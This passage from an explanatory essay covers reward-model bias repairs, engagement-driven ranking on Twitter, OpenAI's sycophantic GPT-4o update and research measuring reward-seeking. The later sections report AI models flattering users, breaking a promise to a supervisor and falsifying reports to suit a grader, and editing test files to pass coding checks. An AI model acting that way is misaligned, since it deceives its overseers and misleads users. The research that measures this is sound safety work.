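| Average length of reply, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the chatbot expressed | 80% | 84% |
| Chance of expressing more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made replies shorter, but the chatbot also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have judged the penalty a success.

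A simplified calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for each standard deviation of length and 1 point for each standard deviation of confidence. If both traits follow a bell curve in the original model's replies and training is ideal, the average of each trait shifts by its own weight plus the other trait's weight times the correlation between them. If longer replies hedge more, so that the correlation is −0.5, confidence rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 standard deviations. Without the reward for length, confidence rises by a full standard deviation, even though the reward for confidence is unchanged, because training no longer favors the longer replies that hedge more.

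If the two traits had been unrelated in the original model's replies, confidence would have risen by 1 both before and after the repair, so the outcome depends on the language model as well as the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases with identical audit results, in which the same repair succeeds, succeeds while shifting another bias, substitutes one bias for another, or overcorrects. An auditor can't tell these cases apart using any score calculated on a fixed set of audit replies, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every reply. The auditor must instead compare the policies trained before and after the repair, measuring the true reward and the other suspect traits in each.

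In the experiment, training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Whether the reward model's higher scores for confident answers were responsible is less clear, since a chatbot trained to be brief might drop its caveats and reasoning anyway. Training on the length penalty without a reward model would help separate these explanations. The audit of length would not have detected the damage under either explanation.

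Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published method that corrects a reward model's scores for length after the model has produced them. The method reduced the average correlation between length and score across a whole set of questions from 0.32 to 0.04. But a chatbot learns from how the scores of possible replies to the same question compare, and in those comparisons the method overcorrected. Four of the five reward models now favoured shorter replies, and for three of these the link with length was stronger than before the correction. When one of the corrected models selected answers to maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

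Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found, counting their own re-tests, that five lowered the true reward in at least one setting. Twelve improved the trained policy's results, but the papers did not report enough about other traits to rule out substitution. For the other 13, the true reward of a trained policy was not measured. Most of these repairs may work, but the published evidence does not establish this. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose would need the same test, because it too acts on a single trait. For example, among replies to Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a penalty on agreement might also change length.

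### Mistake or preference

Every repair assumes that someone has decided which traits are spurious. Lamparth and colleagues call a trait spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it once the other traits are known, and they acknowledge that preference data alone cannot fully settle which traits qualify. *RM-Bench* settles this in advance by fixing which reply is better and then varying the style. That is reasonable for a maths problem with one right answer, but less so for a cooking question from a beginner, who may want every step spelled out in a numbered list.

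Raters in Community Alignment clearly preferred bullet points overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of them preferred paragraphs. A reward model with a general bonus for lists serves these people badly, but removing the bonus would make the model worse for everyone else. When the researchers fitted a separate weight on this trait for each person, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, they predicted the person's other choices slightly better. They suggest limiting such adjustments to traits like formatting, because adjusting replies to each user's politics could create echo chambers.

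The votes against refusals on LMArena are harder to dismiss as misrepresenting what the voters wanted. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of the votes that most clearly favoured an unsafe reply over a refusal. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2 per cent on RewardBench 2's safety questions, up from 8.9 per cent, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Its other scores hardly changed. This improved the safety score by overruling the voters, and the case for doing so rests on the harm that unsafe replies could do, which the votes don't measure.

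A preference for longer messages can have more than one explanation. Suppose Ana's assistant describes each flat in a message, and she keeps picking the flats with longer messages. She may value the extra detail about damp and bus routes, or she may take a long message as a sign that the assistant has looked carefully. An auditor could test whether length itself influences her by padding some messages with empty sentences and seeing whether she still picks those flats. If she does, the auditor still wouldn't know whether she wants length to influence her. The auditor could then tell her that the extra sentences contained nothing about the flat, and ask whether she would rather have the short version.

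## Observation of recommenders and chatbots in use

Social media platforms decide what to show each user largely by predicting how that user will react. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would retweet a post, reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Such a system infers what people want from what they do, as Samuelson proposed, but much of the behavior it records is more like a reflex than a choice.

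### When more use means less benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a model of online platforms around the example of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips. A guest who has eaten nearly the whole bowl may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. Their model assumes that the platform wants only to benefit its users, so the harm in it does not come from selling advertisements.

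A user in the model looks at one item after another. Each item is worth v on average to her considered self while her interest lasts, and it costs her W, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. After each item, her interest survives with probability q. But with probability p the item also appeals to her impulsive self, which moves on to the next item before she can think about leaving. Once her interest has gone, she therefore keeps scrolling until an item fails to trigger the impulse. On average,

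items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. Her interest then lasts for five items, each with a net benefit of 1, and every further item has a net benefit of −1.

| Strength of impulse p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the third, her use nearly doubles while her benefit falls by four fifths. At p = 0.9 a visit would be worth −4, and she stops visiting because she can foresee this. A platform that tracked only the length of her visits would record steady improvement until she left.

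Longer visits can also mean that the user benefits more. If the platform had instead held her interest for nine items (q = 8/9) without any pull on her impulses, her visit would be just as long, but her benefit would be 9 instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish the two cases by visit length. A pull on her impulses isn't always bad either, because compelling items may also be better ones. If v = 2 + 0.8p, her benefit rises from 5 at p = 0 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9, where her visits are longest.

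Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the considered self's preferences should take priority. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner cannot avoid normative assumptions of this kind, but someone who enjoys an idle evening of scrolling might dispute this one. Kleinberg and colleagues did not measure any users, but they cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. Those results are consistent with the model but do not test it.

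### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected, through each person's browser, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. At the same time, they collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. These served as a baseline, since people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

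The participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said how it made them feel about each political side. The table shows how the tweets the algorithm chose differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average tweet chosen by the algorithm above 68 per cent of the recent ones.

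| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
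| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, but the preference reversed for political tweets, where the algorithm chose much angrier material. Twitter's experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform. These findings resemble the model's result that more time on a platform may not mean more benefit, but they come from different studies, and nobody measured both time and benefit in the same people.

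The Twitter audit recorded reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. Its participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Guess and colleagues (2023) studied the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps. Neither study could capture how ranking changes what people write.

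### Ranking by what users say they want

An obvious remedy is to ask users what they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, then picking the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets available for each person. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's selection.

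However, the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side. Users saw fewer attacks on their own side and about as many on their opponents. The new selection was based on what users said they wanted to see, which for some included insults to their opponents. It did not differ significantly from the algorithm's selection in how it made readers feel about either side.

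Many tweets tied, since there were only three possible answers. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and users didn't see a larger share of tweets from their own side. This tie-break adds a judgement that the users had not expressed, that hostility is bad. The simulation also had very few tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome, but it would have trouble getting the answers, because users seldom fill in surveys about what they have just read.

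### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

Chatbot users do give explicit feedback, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained partly on those clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

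OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added the thumbs data as another signal and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering reply and the thumbs data add 2. If the thumbs data have a fifth of the weight, the reply scores 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4, and training discourages flattery. If they have two fifths, it scores 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, and training encourages flattery, even though neither signal has changed.

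Before the release, the new version of the model had generally done well on OpenAI's standard tests of abilities and behaviour, although none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it also seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

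The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured success by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on these measures. The misleading reward functions that Tien and colleagues studied had passed their tests for a similar reason. Only the expert testers provided a different kind of evidence.

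In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities. In the later account, it added tests for sycophancy before each release, a trial phase for volunteers, and a commitment to block a release over behaviour problems even when the figures look good.

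The episode shows what field evidence can add to an audit. Auditors had found that people tend to favour replies that agree with them, and here a company saw a released product become sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and a fault that OpenAI had not caught in testing became obvious within two days of general use. The cause is hard to establish from such evidence, because several things changed at once and OpenAI's accounts do not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs data.

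### Models that act on what the grader rewards

Training that rewards agreeable replies can make a chatbot flatter users even if it has no information about who is scoring it. A trained model might instead work out which outputs its grader, the process that scores them, will reward, and produce those. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and disregards the request.

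Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research measured this tendency without relying on what a model writes about its reasoning. They changed the model's information about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. To do this, they trained copies of the model further on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides that described what the grader rewards. They did not just put the information in the prompt, because a capable model may treat it as a test.

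Each set of documents also described someone who wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted, such as OpenAI's leadership or the model's users. Without this conflict, a model trying to help users might infer that they shared the grader's taste. A second copy of the model learned from documents that swapped the two parties' preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whom the model follows.

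Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. They began with coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's preference had more influence as training went on, while the relative influence of users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

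The next test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it could not complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
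| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot mostly did what it had learned the grader would reward, whichever side leadership was on. The 87 per cent is close to how often it broke the promise before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to cheat. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

Models that already cheat should score highly on such a measure. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained versions of two open models that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

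Reward-seeking is a different fault from a bias in the reward model, and it needs a different remedy. If a reward model overrates long replies, auditors can find the error in its scores and developers can try to correct it. But a reward-seeking model may have learned from a perfectly accurate grader. It then behaves as its developers intend while the grader rewards that behaviour, so its scores show no problem. Its behaviour may change once it has different information about the grader, or none. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) likewise separate exploiting surface traits, such as length and flattery, from treating the evaluator itself as something to manipulate, and argue that training on the first can lead to the second.

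The o3 snapshots were not released products, and the evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. When the researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The study therefore shows that training can produce this tendency, but not how common it is in the chatbots people use. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Claude Opus 4.8 model showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading, though awareness of a grader is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour to suit it.

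### What people say they want from AI

Companies that want to look beyond clicks can ask people directly. The PRISM dataset, collected in late 2023, contains 1,500 people's written instructions for how an AI model should behave, along with their ratings of real replies. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the instructions by the values they expressed. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49 per cent, followed by friendly helpfulness at 23 per cent, and usefulness and politeness at 22 per cent each.

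Even those who asked for truth wanted different things. Some wanted claims backed by expert consensus, some wanted every side of a question, and others wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness was suppressing. People also disagreed about whether a chatbot should seem human. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned this, 57 per cent were in favour, 33 per cent were against, and the rest were ambivalent. Of the 11 per cent who mentioned restrictions on what a chatbot may say, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent did not.

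These percentages may be too low, because people wrote only a few sentences and may not have mentioned what they took for granted. The respondents were also all English-speaking online workers, and two human coders agreed only moderately about which values a text expressed, so the finding that people disagree is more reliable than any single percentage.

People can also ask for one thing and pick another. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in 50 of the PRISM conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user chose the reply with the most errors. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they show how a preference for truth can be missing from the data, since users can't take an error into account if they don't notice it.

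Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, made the comparison on a larger scale, with 1,396 of the same participants and 29,347 replies. Participants had rated how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. The researchers tested whether people who cared more about a quality also gave higher ratings to replies that had more of it. They found no such link when they measured the quality using text features designed to represent it, but they did find one when they used other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the reply. So people's statements may have been accurate, and the text features may have been a poor measure of what they meant.

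Specific requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. But information about a person hardly helped predict which reply they would prefer. The best use of personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's preferences together raised it by 1.11. People differed consistently in their tastes, but about six conversations each provided too little data to learn each person's tastes well.

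### Choosing a yardstick

To show that engagement is a poor guide to what users value, researchers need another measure of those values. The Twitter audit used answers to a survey question, which left out the effect of a tweet on the people it attacked. OpenAI's measure, long-term satisfaction, would account for regret, but a user might remain satisfied for years with a chatbot that never contradicts her. These measures are also proxies. When two of them disagree, at least one must be missing something, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which, and even two that agree may both have missed the same thing.

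People's choices sometimes predict their later decisions better than their stated preferences do. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent that saw only a person's choices predicted 74 per cent of her decisions in 13 new pairs, compared with 71 per cent for an agent that saw only her instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Instructions written by an AI model that faced the same task worked about as well as the full set of choices, which suggests that people had trouble putting their preferences into words.

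But the agents were judged by how well they predicted people's later choices, which favors an agent that learns from choices. That agent's advantage was largest for people whose choices more often broke the standard rules of rational decision-making under risk. If those people would regard such choices as mistakes, the more accurate agent was better at repeating their mistakes. Letting people decide which kind of evidence an agent should use would not be enough either. When Ellis and Huang let participants decide, the participants did no better than chance at picking the agent that predicted them more accurately.
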